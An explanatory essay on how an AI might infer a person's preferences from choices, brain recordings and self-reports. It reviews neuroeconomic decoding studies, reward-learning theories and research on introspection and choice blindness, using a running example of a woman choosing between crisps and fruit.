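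The researchers divided each brain's grey matter into about 45,000 small cubes, called voxels. For each pair of snacks they labelled one at random as the target, and calculated how much more strongly each voxel had responded to the target than to the other snack. If D is the list of these differences and γ a list of weights, one for each voxel, then

P(person chooses the target) = exp(γ₀ + γ·D) / (1 + exp(γ₀ + γ·D))

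This is the noisy-choice formula with a weighted sum of brain activity in place of a difference in reward. Each person made only 50 choices, and a model with 45,000 weights could fit any 50 choices perfectly without predicting the next one. Smith and colleagues therefore kept the 1 per cent of voxels that best separated chosen from rejected snacks, and used LASSO, a method that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to zero. They fitted the model to 48 of a person's choices, predicted the other two, and repeated this until they had predicted all 50.

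Accuracy for their first ten volunteers was suspiciously high, at well above 80 per cent. The same snack had appeared in several pairs, and among so many voxels there was usually one that happened to respond to that snack alone. The model could use this voxel to identify the snack. If the training data showed a person choosing the snack in some pairs, the model predicted that they would choose it in others, without finding any brain activity that tracked value. For the other 17 people in the analysis, each snack appeared in only one pair.

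With this flaw removed, the model predicted 61.3 per cent of choices, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 44 to 76 per cent across the 17 people and was significantly better than chance for nine of them. Among those nine it averaged 68 per cent, and the model's confidence was a reasonable guide to how often it was right. For the other eight, the model was right 53.5 per cent of the time, although its confidence implied an accuracy of 72.6 per cent. An AI that used such a decoder would need to check it separately on each person.

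Suppose an AI estimates from Ana's record that she has an 80 per cent chance of choosing crisps tonight. If a scan that is right 61.3 per cent of the time also pointed to crisps, and its errors were independent of those in the record, the chance would rise to 86 per cent. If the scan pointed to fruit, the chance would fall to 72 per cent, and the AI should still predict crisps.

Smith and colleagues had better results predicting the average value a group placed on new snacks, because much of the noise cancels out across people. That may be enough for an economist forecasting demand, but it is of little use to an AI that serves one person. Smith and colleagues also did not test whether scans add anything to what people say when asked.

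Webb and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people viewed 20 consumer goods in a scanner and later chose between all 190 possible pairs, twice. Predicting that a person would choose the item that had produced more brain activity was right 56 per cent of the time, rising to 83 per cent for the items furthest apart in the ranking. Webb and colleagues found a "startling degree of measurement error". Even a model that made better use of the scans barely matched one based on the goods' prices and quality ratings. Combining the two worked better than either alone, so the scans may contain something that prices and ratings miss.

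### What the decoders are checked against

Better scanners would reduce the measurement error, but every one of these studies also needs a standard for how much an option is worth, and takes it from choices. The juice experiments calculate each juice's value from what the monkey drinks, and Smith and colleagues choose the weights that best predict which snack a person will pick. They count a forecast as one that "reveals preferences" if it identifies what the person would choose. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* notes that when economists say brain activity reflects the "subjective value" of a food, they mean what a person chooses, often measured by how much that person will pay, and not how pleasant that person consciously finds it.

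In the dispute about Ana's kitchen table, suppose the AI trains a decoder on evenings when the crisps are in view, and the pull of the packet really is an error. The decoder will predict her choices most accurately if it counts whatever brain activity accompanies that pull as part of the value of crisps. If it pointed to fruit on an evening when she ate crisps, its weights would be adjusted to correct the mismatch. The scan would then agree with her choices because the decoder had been trained to match them.

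An experimenter could train the decoder on something else, such as the ratings Smith and colleagues collected of how much people liked each snack, from −3 to 3. But Ana's own reports would then be the standard for what she prefers. The parts of an algorithm don't come labeled, so whoever trains the decoder has to supply the label from outside the brain. A decoder can still be useful where the label is uncontroversial but hard to get, for instance for predicting choices that people have not yet had the chance to make.

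### Does the brain put a price on everything?

Some neuroscientists doubt that there is a general value signal to decode. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), Hayden and Niv argued that the brain does not normally choose by putting options on a common scale. By value they mean a single number that an option has regardless of the alternatives, on a scale that covers food, water and free time alike. They accept that the brain may be able to calculate such numbers, but deny that it usually does.

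One reason to doubt that the brain calculates a total value for each option is that people can choose well without doing so. Someone looking for a flat might compare the rents first, and compare the floor areas only if the rents are similar. A rule of this kind, the priority heuristic, accounts for many oddities of choice, including the Allais paradox and some circular preferences. When experimenters let people uncover facts about options one at a time, people tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next. If they were calculating a total for each option, they would more naturally finish with one option before starting on another.

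The neurons are also hard to interpret. In an early experiment, cells that seemed to encode value responded more strongly to a reward when the alternative was worse than when it was better. This looks more like a ranking of the options than a measure of value on a fixed scale. Some orbitofrontal neurons fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relation to value. Hayden and Niv point out that cells that encoded only the identity of each option could produce this mixture by chance, because most experiments use only a few options.

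They suggest that the brain may instead learn directly what to do. In one well-known algorithm, the actor-critic, a "critic" learns how good a situation is overall, and an "actor" makes an action more likely whenever the result is better than the critic's estimate. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up always taking the third, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. An observer who read those weights as values would conclude that the fourth action was worthless, although it is as good as the third.

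Some evidence suggests that people learn this way. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in 2015, people learned which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. Later they chose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones. They tended to choose the latter, apparently because it had been the right choice in its original pair. An AI could not tell from their choices or the corresponding brain activity which option was worth more to them.

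Hayden and Niv's deepest objection is what they call the neuroeconomic relativity problem. To show that a neuron encodes value and not just preference, an experimenter would have to find a case where the two diverge and see which one its activity tracks. But experimenters measure value through preference, so they have no independent way to identify such a case. As a partial test, Hayden and Niv suggest checking whether neurons' responses have the properties that a real quantity of value should have. If two offers of 0.1 ml of juice are worth the same as one offer of 0.2 ml, the neurons should respond the same way to the pair as to the single offer, even when the animal has never seen the two small offers together. Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had tried this.

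Defenders of a common currency have answers to some of these points. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* explains why a neuron's response might depend on context even if it encodes value. Offer value cells adjust to the range of values available. If the best available offer is worth 2, an offer worth 1 produces half of the cell's full range of response, but if the best is worth 10, it produces a tenth. This adjustment would bias choices if nothing corrected for it. But the monkeys' preferences stayed the same when experimenters changed the range, which implies that the decision circuit does correct for it. An AI decoding these cells would have to make the same correction.

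Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency*, replies to the critics by distinguishing a common currency used in deciding from one used in learning. Ana may reach for crisps out of habit, without comparing anything, and still have acquired the habit through a learning process that weighed salt against effort on one scale. Hayden and Niv agree that reinforcement learning has to add up rewards of different kinds, but deny that those rewards must be as consistent as economic values.

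The stimulation experiments are strong evidence that something like value affects how monkeys choose between juices. It is much less clear that the same signals govern a choice between two jobs, or between seeing a friend and finishing some work, and an AI would need more help with these choices. If Hayden and Niv are right about such cases, a scan might still predict what Ana will pick, but it could not show how much better off she would be for getting it.

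### Wanting and liking

A perfect value signal might also be the wrong thing to serve. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "liking" something, the pleasure of having it, from "wanting" it, the pull towards getting it. Berridge measured liking in rats by their facial reactions, since a rat licks its lips at a sweet taste and gapes at a bitter one. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine stopped seeking food and would starve without help, but they still licked their lips when experimenters put sugar in their mouths.

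Sotala describes another case in which wanting and liking diverge. Rats usually neither want nor like intensely salty food. When their bodies are short of salt, they come to do both, but the wanting starts before they have tasted salt in that state and found that they now enjoy it.

Suppose Ana feels drawn to crisps whenever she sees them but stops enjoying them after a few mouthfuls, while she enjoys fruit to the last bite. She wants crisps more but likes fruit more. A decoder trained on her choices will reflect her wanting rather than her liking, and Hayden and Niv note that neuroeconomic theory deals only with this side of value.

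Sotala argues, as a preliminary conjecture, that an AI should give more weight to liking, because a want without any liking may be closer to a compulsion than to something a person values. This fits Ana's crisps well enough, but it would leave out many preferences. The operator in Soares's example wants a friend to be safe, and a pleasing but false report would not satisfy that preference. People also train for marathons and sit up with sick children without expecting to enjoy it.

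Wanting, in Berridge's sense, is no better a candidate for preference, because a cue such as the sight of a packet can trigger it regardless of what the person thinks of the food. If a preference is an evaluation that takes account of everything that matters to someone, as Hausman holds, then neither wanting nor liking is a preference. Both are evidence of what a person prefers, and when they conflict, an AI has a reason to ask the person.

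### How an innate reward function would train later values

The proposal to serve the brain's reward function targets the source of these present signals. According to Butlin, a normal human reward function probably gives positive values to food, sex and some kinds of social contact, and negative values to injury and illness. It does not include ice cream, books, sports or particular friends, because people have to learn to value those. Butlin describes the innate values as a person's most fundamental, since the others develop from them and depend on circumstances. If Ana had grown up somewhere without crisps, for example, she would crave something else.

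The standard account of how this learning works is temporal-difference learning. The brain keeps an estimate V of how much reward will follow from each situation. Whenever the situation changes, it compares what it expected with what it got:

prediction error = reward + γ × V(next situation) − V(present situation)

It then moves its estimate for the earlier situation partway towards the new information. Suppose that as a child Ana hears a packet rustle and then tastes a crisp, and that her innate reward function assigns 10 to the taste and 0 to the sound. Let γ be 0.9, and let each estimate move by half the prediction error.

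| After | Value of the rustle | Value of eating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 packet | 0 | 5 |
| 2 packets | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 packets | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Many packets | 9 | 10 |

The sound has acquired nearly all the value of the taste, although it was never a reward itself. Money could become valuable in the same way, through what it buys.

The strongest evidence for this account comes from neurons that release dopamine. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) recounts that these neurons change their firing when a reward is unexpected or when an expected reward fails to arrive, as the equation predicts. Songbirds show that the reward need not come from outside the body. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it, and its dopamine neurons fire more when a note comes out better than expected and less when it is worse.

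Mineault and colleagues stress that real reward functions have many components and change over a lifetime, and that many rewards depend on the state of the body. Water is very rewarding to a thirsty person but stops being rewarding once they have drunk enough. Food never loses its reward so completely, perhaps because the body can store fat. Some researchers blame food's lasting reward for obesity now that very palatable food is always available.

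### Working back to the reward function

One of several ways Mineault and colleagues consider for finding out the brain's goals is to train artificial neural networks on different tasks and see whose internal activity most resembles the brain's. If a network trained on one task matched a brain region much better than the other networks did, that would suggest the region has a similar goal. So far the method has not been precise enough to tell goals apart. Networks trained to predict the next word and networks trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain activity of people listening to podcasts, including people who spoke only English. On nine datasets from the visual system, scores for similarity to the brain had hardly risen in six years.

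Another route is to record prediction errors from dopamine neurons and solve the equation for the reward. The observer also needs to know the brain's estimates V, because otherwise the ambiguity of potential-based shaping returns. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every reward and subtracting Φ(s) from every estimate leaves every prediction error unchanged. Once Ana knows what to expect from a trip to the shop, her prediction errors are zero whether she goes for the crisps or for the walk. An observer could learn more by watching her form a new taste from the start. Mineault and colleagues add that dopamine neurons carry a mixture of signals that depend on the animal's internal state and change over time.

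Researchers could also combine inverse reinforcement learning with brain recordings, so that each method rules out some explanations the other allows. Several studies have inferred rewards from behaviour and then looked for matching brain activity, but Mineault and colleagues found that these studies had generally not used the prediction errors themselves. Most studies of reward in people isolate one mechanism at a time, for instance with gambling tasks, and reveal little about curiosity or affection. Tracing the circuits directly is more practical in flies and mice.

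Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has proposed a theory of where the human reward function is and how it connects to things people learn about. As an essay in the magazine Asterisk explains, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and builds a model of the world from experience, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose rules are largely fixed by the genes. By his rough estimate, the learning subsystem makes up 96 per cent of the brain.

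The theory has to explain how fixed rules can respond to ideas that evolution could not foresee. In the essay's example, someone makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire and feels ashamed. The steering subsystem produces the bad feeling, but it has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes suggests that circuits he calls Thought Assessors link the steering subsystem to concepts in the cortex. Each one learns to predict a particular reaction of the steering subsystem, such as crying, laughing or getting goosebumps, from activity in the cortex. It strengthens its connections to the neurons that help it predict the reaction and weakens the rest. A baby laughs when something is slightly alarming but basically safe, as in tickling or peekaboo. As the assessor for laughter learns which patterns of thought come before laughing, more abstract situations, such as an awkward remark, can trigger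 laughter too.

Some findings fit the theory. A disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if many detailed rules had evolved there. Researchers have also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. But according to the essay, the theory is "far from validated in its details", and testing it properly would probably take very large brain-mapping projects.

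Byrnes's purpose also differs from Butlin's. Byrnes hopes to understand the innate drives behind human kindness and moral feeling, edit them, and build them into an AI as its own motives. This might produce an AI that cared about Ana, but it would still have to find out what she wanted for the evening, and knowing about innate drives such as hunger for salt would not help it do that.

### Would it be a good target?

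Butlin sees some reason to hope that a life high in reward would be good for the person living it. If the reward function rewards social contact only when the relationships are real, such a life would have plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. The goods most likely to be missing are what philosophers call perfectionist goods, such as knowledge, achievement and excellence at work or play. But people seem to have an innate drive to explore and learn, and some researchers explain this drive by proposing that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If they are right, a life high in reward would also include gaining knowledge and developing abilities.

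His doubts begin with where to draw the boundary of the agent. In textbook reinforcement learning, the environment sends the agent a reward, but an animal's brain has to produce the reward signal itself from sensory input. The computer scientist Andrew Barto therefore argues that the agent, in the technical sense, is something like a little person inside the mind, and that the rest of the brain belongs to its environment. On this view, an AI could give Ana a life of high reward by stimulating her brain with an electrode. If the agent is instead the whole of Ana, and her reward function applies to food and friendship, the electrode gives her no reward. The equations work equally well with either boundary, so someone has to choose between them.

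Another doubt is that an AI serving the brain's reward function might have reason to put Ana in Robert Nozick's imagined Experience Machine, which would give her any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank. Many philosophers think that life in the machine would not be good. The AI would have this reason if pleasure is what the function rewards, but not necessarily if pleasure is only a signal that reward has arrived, or one kind of reward among several. Neuroscientists have not settled which of these is true.

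The brain also appears to have more than one system for learning values, such as one for habits and one for planning, and these may use different reward functions. An AI would then need a way to weigh those functions against each other, and the brain may not contain a way to do this. Butlin also allows that reinforcement learning may be a poor model of how people come to value things, in which case people might not have reward functions at all.

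Even if these doubts could be answered, the proposal would ignore much of what people care about. Butlin lists particular friendships among the things that are not innate rewards. An AI that served only the innate reward function would have no reason to protect Ana's oldest friendship if a new one would be equally rewarding. A vegetarian's innate function may well favour meat, and the AI would count that taste but not the principle. People learned these commitments through innate rewards, but that is no reason to treat them as mere means to those rewards. A complete account of the reward function would help an AI explain why Ana values what she does, and perhaps predict how her tastes would change. But the function seems clearly worse as a target for the AI than the values it gave rise to.

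### Learned values and feelings

Sotala treats those learned values as the target. He suggests that human values are concepts that people associate with past rewards and come to care about for their own sake. The brain may record how good or bad each concept is as a feeling attached to it, which would explain why feelings spread from one concept to another. Someone with a fear of snakes may turn down trips to the zoo, then become anxious about any occasion where a friend might suggest one, just as the value of crisps spread back to the rustle of the packet.

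An AI following this account would first work out what a person finds rewarding, then map their concepts and the feelings that go with them, and use the map to rank possible outcomes. It would also check its own plans against the map, so if Ana were repelled by the thought of an AI rewriting her brain, the AI would not do it, however much reward the new brain would receive.

Sotala thinks that knowing the reasons behind a value would help an AI apply it to new situations. For example, American law once held that landowners controlled the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of aircraft, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the change. An AI that knew only the old rule would have had to forbid flights, but one that knew what owners cared about might have seen that aircraft high overhead did them little harm.

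The account is less useful when a person's feelings conflict. Ana may feel warmly about the taste of crisps and also about being someone who eats well, and the map would show both feelings but not which should decide the order. Sotala acknowledges that his framework does not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires and is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

Gordon Worley, who also writes about AI alignment, has proposed grounding preferences, desires and values in valence, which is how good or bad a mental state feels. He connects valence with the theory that the brain works to reduce errors in its predictions. On that view, things seem good to people when they bring the world and the brain's predictions closer together. A familiar objection is that the best way to avoid surprises would be to sit in a dark, quiet room. Defenders of the theory reply that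 evolution has fixed some predictions, such as that one will be warm and fed, so a hungry person in a dark room has a large error to correct. But those fixed predictions then play the same role as an innate reward function, and an AI would still have to find out what they are.

### Training AI on brain signals

Some researchers want to use brain data to train AI systems directly, without first building a theory of value. According to Mineault and colleagues, experiments had shown by late 2024 that fine-tuning image-recognition models on neural and cognitive data could make them more robust with unfamiliar images, better at learning from a single example, and closer to humans in how they categorize things. There was much less work on language and sound. In one project, people watched about 50 hours of the television series *Friends* in a scanner, and early results suggested that the brain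 scans could improve audio models.

Mineault and colleagues think brain data would be worth collecting either when behaviour cannot provide the information at all or when a scan can provide it more efficiently. The second condition is hard to meet because behaviour is so informative. Speech carries about 39 bits a second, while the best fMRI system in their survey decoded text at about 7 bits a second, and electrodes in the brain decoded attempted speech at about 13. These decoding rates measure how well a machine can recover what a person sees or is trying to say, which is usually much easier to check than what they value.

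In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain", which would use brain signals alongside the ratings that developers now collect from people. Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company, argues that ratings are only a partial record of how people evaluate things. All voluntary actions originate in brain activity, so a good enough recording of that activity would contain everything that can be learned from the actions, and more.

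Brain recordings are appealing because they contain information that clicks don't, but nobody has labelled that information. Suppose a rater clicks on a flattering answer while a region of their brain responds more strongly to the blunt one. The developers would have to decide whether that activity shows a truer preference, surprise, or the effort of reading something unwelcome. Calibrating the signal against clicks wouldn't help them decide, because the signal would then at best reproduce the clicks.

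The paper is theoretical. It cites studies in which brain signals improved systems for recognising images and controlling robots, and others that partly reconstructed people's imagined or inner speech, but it describes the approach as largely unexplored for higher mental functions. Together with the snack study, this work shows that brain recordings can help a machine perceive, move, and predict some people's simple choices. None of these experiments tested whether an AI trained on brain signals serves people's preferences better than one trained on their choices and words. To test that, researchers would first need a standard for what people preferred that did not come from the brain recordings.

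## Learning preferences from what people say

Someone has to label a record of choices or brain activity, and Ana can do this herself. She can say that she prefers fruit, that she eats crisps because the packet is in front of her, or that she wishes she ate fewer of them. To learn from these remarks, an AI needs a way to turn them into an estimate of what she wants. It also has to account for how reliable they are, because people are often wrong about why they do things.

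Rating scales are the simplest case. If Ana rates fruit 6 out of 7 and crisps 4, an AI could assume that

rating = a + b × value + noise

where b is the number of points she adds for each unit of value. Fruit is then worth about 2/b more to her than crisps. Like β in the noisy-choice model, b is hard to pin down. A flatmate who rates the same snacks 7 and 1 may care more about snacks than Ana does, or may just use more of the scale.

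Scales also represent very large differences poorly. If Ana gave a friend's safety a 7 and rated everything else in proportion, every snack would score close to zero. She would probably still give fruit a 6, without noticing that she had switched scales. An AI with only her ratings would not detect the switch either, so it would need other evidence about how people use scales.

### Instructions and descriptions

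In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) distinguish instructions, which tell an AI what to do, from descriptions, which tell it what is good. An instruction such as "Buy the pears" settles one purchase, while a description such as "I like fruit" can guide many.

In their model, a speaker knows the reward function and wants a listener to choose well. The speaker expects the listener to take words literally. A literal listener obeys an instruction if it can and otherwise picks at random. Given a description, it rules out the reward functions that don't fit and acts on the rest. If the listener will make H choices, and the speaker can see the options only for the first, the value of saying something is

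U(words) = (1/H) × (expected reward now) + (1 − 1/H) × (expected reward from a later choice)

The speaker is a noisy chooser whose options are things to say, so the probability of saying something is proportional to exp(β × U(words)). A cleverer listener can then work backwards:

P(reward function | words) ∝ P(words | reward function) × P(reward function)

Suppose the shop has pears and crisps today, and will have apples and crisps next time. The AI knows that pears are worth 1 to Ana and crisps 0. It thinks she is equally likely to enjoy all fruit, so that apples are also worth 1, or to enjoy only pears, so that apples are worth −1. She can give an instruction, "Buy the pears", or a description, "I like fruit". Either gets her pears today. On the next trip, a literal AI would choose at random between apples and crisps if she had given the instruction, and would buy apples if she had given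 the description. The calculation below uses H = 2 and β = 3.

| | Ana likes all fruit | Ana likes only pears |
|---|---|---|
| Value of "Buy the pears" | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75 | ½ × 1 + ½ × (−0.5) = 0.25 |
| Value of "I like fruit" | ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 | ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0 |
| Chance that she says "Buy the pears" | 32% | 68% |

If Ana says "Buy the pears", the AI should think there is a 68 per cent chance that she dislikes apples, because she would probably have said so if she liked all fruit.

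This works only if Ana was thinking about the next trip. If she had only today in mind, either sentence would have served her equally well, and the AI should infer nothing about apples. Sumers and colleagues therefore also built a listener that estimates H and the reward function together. It treats an instruction as a sign that the speaker is thinking about the present, so it generalises from it more cautiously.

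The model was tested on 99 people who played guides advising tourists on which mushrooms to pick. Green mushrooms were worth 2 points and blue ones −2, while spots added 1 and stripes subtracted 1. The guides chose their advice from menus and knew whether each tourist would visit zero, one or three more patches. They mostly gave instructions to tourists with no more patches to visit and descriptions to the others. After one piece of advice, a literal listener would earn an average of 0.79 points per later choice, compared with 0 for picking at random and 1.75 for picking perfectly. The listener that also estimated H would earn 0.94, and listeners that assumed a fixed H would earn 0.83 or 0.91.

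The guides had learned the value of each mushroom before they started, so the experiment shows that people can communicate a reward function they already know, but not how well Ana knows her own.

### What words add to choices

Choices reveal little about situations that never arise, but people can talk about those situations. Sumers and colleagues give the example of poisonous mushrooms that the listener has never come across. Ana could tell the AI never to buy peanuts because a cousin who sometimes visits is allergic to them, which the AI might not learn from years of watching her eat.

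People can also give reasons. An observer reading Ana's algorithm could not tell whether she avoided fruit because she expected it to be no longer fresh or because she liked it less. If she says "I'd eat the fruit if it were fresh", the AI has evidence for the first explanation and reason to buy smaller amounts more often.

A person can also say that one of her habits is a mistake. If she says that she eats crisps only because they are on the table, and wishes she didn't, she is supplying the normative assumption that eating them for that reason is an error. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because speaking is also behaviour, and for any reward function there is some planner that would produce her words. An AI that believes her is assuming that people have some authority over which of their habits count as mistakes. Many people would accept that assumption more readily than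 one a programmer chose for them.

### Whether values are made of words

So far, we have treated words as evidence of preferences that exist independently of language. Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, argues that human values are mostly linguistic concepts.

Millidge begins by observing that innate rewards strongly guide people who are hungry or in danger but give much less direction to people whose basic needs are met. Those people fall back on ideas about what they should do, which they learned largely from the way others talk. On this account, the brain learns how words and ideas go together much as a language model does, including how a concept such as honesty relates to other concepts. Other people's praise and blame then attach reward to these concepts.

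Sotala also described values as concepts with feelings attached. Millidge puts more weight on culture and on associations between words. If people often hear two political positions mentioned together, their approval of one can spread to the other, even when neither implies the other. Millidge thinks much propaganda works this way.

If this is right, Ana values the concept of "eating well" itself, and her talk of it is more than a rough translation of some signal deeper in her brain. She acquired the concept largely through language, so an AI trained on human writing could learn the same concept from a similar source. Millidge therefore thinks researchers looking for human values should pay less attention to innate reward circuits than Steven Byrnes does.

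Byrnes replied that words don't seem especially important. People can easily value one sense of a word and not another, and they sometimes struggle to put their values into words. Some people also have much less of an inner monologue than others. Byrnes was open to the idea that linguistic concepts might be enough to point a language model towards the right things, but saw no reason to favour them in a theory of people. He also thought that innate drives keep working after people have eaten, since a well-fed person still cares about status.

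Millidge answered that "linguistic" was meant to include abstract concepts in the cortex, most of which correspond to words. This brings the two positions closer but weakens the case for relying on what people say, because a concept can correspond closely to a word and still differ from what someone says when asked about it.

Byrnes also suspects that people's desires about their own desires come disproportionately from the drive for status. Someone might enjoy thinking about studying Swahili but dislike doing it, and so keep intending to start. Another critic worried that the part of the mind that produces speech may also be the part that tracks social rules, so an AI that learned from it would serve society's norms more than the person. When Ana says "I prefer fruit", she might be expressing something she values or repeating something she has learned to say to doctors. Millidge describes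 the whole account as speculative, and the exchange produced no experiment to decide between these possibilities.

### How well people know their reasons

Ana's remark about the packet helps the AI only if she is right about what makes her eat crisps. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually all denied that it had affected them.

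People also report influences that had no effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent said it had lowered at least one rating. Other students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description did not change the extract's emotional impact, but 86 per cent of those who read it said it had made the extract more powerful. Students who read the extract without the description predicted almost exactly the same effect.

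Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own reactions much as an outsider would, by looking for a plausible cause. Such explanations should be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. People easily overlook a packet's position as a cause, so most people in Ana's kitchen would probably explain their choice by their taste in snacks.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that the studies had weaknesses. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better. Some shoppers may have denied that position influenced them to avoid looking foolish. Others may have been right that something else mattered more to them.

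These mistakes were about why people responded as they did. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* notes that Nisbett and Wilson thought people knew their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers could. That makes Ana's statement "I prefer fruit" more trustworthy than her explanation of it.

However, some of the older experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed suggest that people's evaluations can change without their noticing. In one, people who were afraid of snakes heard what they believed was their own heartbeat, which stayed steady whenever they saw a picture of a snake. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, but did not report being less afraid. In another, students wrote essays against their own views under conditions that usually shift people towards the view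 they defend. Their opinions shifted, but they said they had already held the new ones a week earlier. If an AI's suggestions had changed Ana's tastes and it asked her whether they had, she might honestly say no.

### Choice blindness

Almost thirty years later, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) observed in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was famous but no research programme was continuing its work. They had developed a new method to revive that work.

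The group reported its first experiment in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

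People noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13 per cent) at the time. The figure rose to at most 26 per cent when it included those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. People detected more switches when they had unlimited time to choose, but they still noticed at most 27 per cent at the time, even with faces that looked quite different. When the group later tried a similar trick with foods and drinks, people noticed no more than half of the switches, even between tastes as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

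People's explanations for switched photographs were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Some people cited features that only the rejected face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph in front of them looked solemn, so some trace of the first decision had evidently survived.

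If an AI showed Ana a basket of food and asked whether it was what she had picked, her "yes" would therefore be weak evidence that she had, and a detailed explanation would add little. The AI might also have influenced her choice. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* compares people's blindness to such influences with "forcing", in which a magician steers a spectator to one option and the spectator reports choosing freely.

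People in the experiment with faces may still have had preferences. They had little reason to remember which of two strangers they found more attractive, and many may have had only a slight preference. *People confabulate with high confidence* supports the idea that the strength of a preference matters. The experimenters used brain activity to estimate which of two objects, such as a face or a spiral, someone had attended to more, and gave false feedback on a quarter of trials. The paper reports that people invented answers with high confidence when the internal evidence for their decision was weak. Ana may therefore be least reliable when she hardly prefers one snack to another, which is also when a mistake by the AI would do the least harm.

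### When self-reports are accurate

More recent work gives a better picture of self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby. The researchers worked out from the choices how much weight each person gave each attribute, and compared these weights with the ones the person reported.

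The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out reduced the correlations for homes only to 0.75 and 0.82. Before learning the results, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes.

People might have achieved this accuracy by looking back at their own choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed the choices to other people and paid them to guess the weights. The choosers' reports explained more of the variation in the weights than the observers' guesses did, twice as much for homes and five times as much for films. This is good evidence that people know something about their choices that an observer does not, though the choosers might have drawn partly on memories of earlier choices.

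These results fit Nisbett and Wilson's prediction, because the attributes were in plain view and were sensible reasons for choosing. The participants also knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose. Ana, by contrast, has no table in her kitchen listing the attributes that might affect her choices, such as the position of a packet. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were not reliably more accurate. An AI would therefore have to check Ana's reports against her choices to find out how accurate they are.

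*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023) likewise compares how much people say they want various outcomes with the preferences revealed by their choices, in five experiments with 2,191 participants. Such a comparison can show whether people's words match their choices, but not whether they chose as they wanted to. If Ana says she cares more about health than salt, but her snack choices suggest the reverse, she may be wrong about herself, or she may be describing a standard she often fails to meet.

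### Reasons invented on the spot

In *The Mind Is Flat*, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater makes the much more radical claim that no one has ever had inner beliefs or desires that guided their behaviour. Readers can immediately explain why Anna Karenina jumped under the train, even though she is fictional and has no mind to report on. They can just as quickly explain why they themselves took the train to London, mentioning carbon emissions, traffic and parking. Chater thinks they invent both explanations as they speak. If he is right, neither a better questionnaire nor a better scanner could uncover Ana's real preference.

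People can easily invent reasons, but this does not show that they always do. If the participants in Morris's study had merely made up plausible stories about their choices, the observers should have done about as well. A reviewer for Times Higher Education liked the idea that people improvise their decisions, but argued that memory is a problem for the claim that the mind has no depths.

Chater thinks that people improvise but try to stay in character, like judges who decide each case by referring to earlier ones and reinterpreting them. This suggests that even invented reasons are worth taking into account, because they can affect later choices. A judge might reach a decision on a hunch and find the legal argument afterwards, but the published argument constrains later decisions. Similarly, Ana might take a pear on Tuesday because the bowl was closer, and then say that she is trying to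 eat better. Her explanation of Tuesday's snack is false, but if she accepts it as a reason, it may be why she walks past the crisps on Friday.

The students' essays are some evidence that this happens, since defending a position moved the students towards it. They also show a risk in asking Ana to explain why fruit is better, because an AI that does so could help create the preference it then reports as a discovery. A reason Ana gave unprompted would be better evidence of what she wants.

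### Reports and commitments

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective has made a mistake in writing, but if the shopper's list doesn't match it, the mistake is in the shopping. Someone who says "I prefer fruit" could be describing what they choose, as the detective's list does, or stating what they mean to choose, as the shopper's does.

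| What Ana means by "I prefer fruit" | What eight evenings of crisps out of ten would show | A sensible response from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| "I usually choose fruit" | She is mistaken | Trust the record over her words |
| "I enjoy fruit more" | She may be mistaken, or something else affects her choices | Ask how she felt after eating each |
| "I mean to eat more fruit" | She has not managed it yet | Buy fruit, and ask whether she wants crisps in the house |

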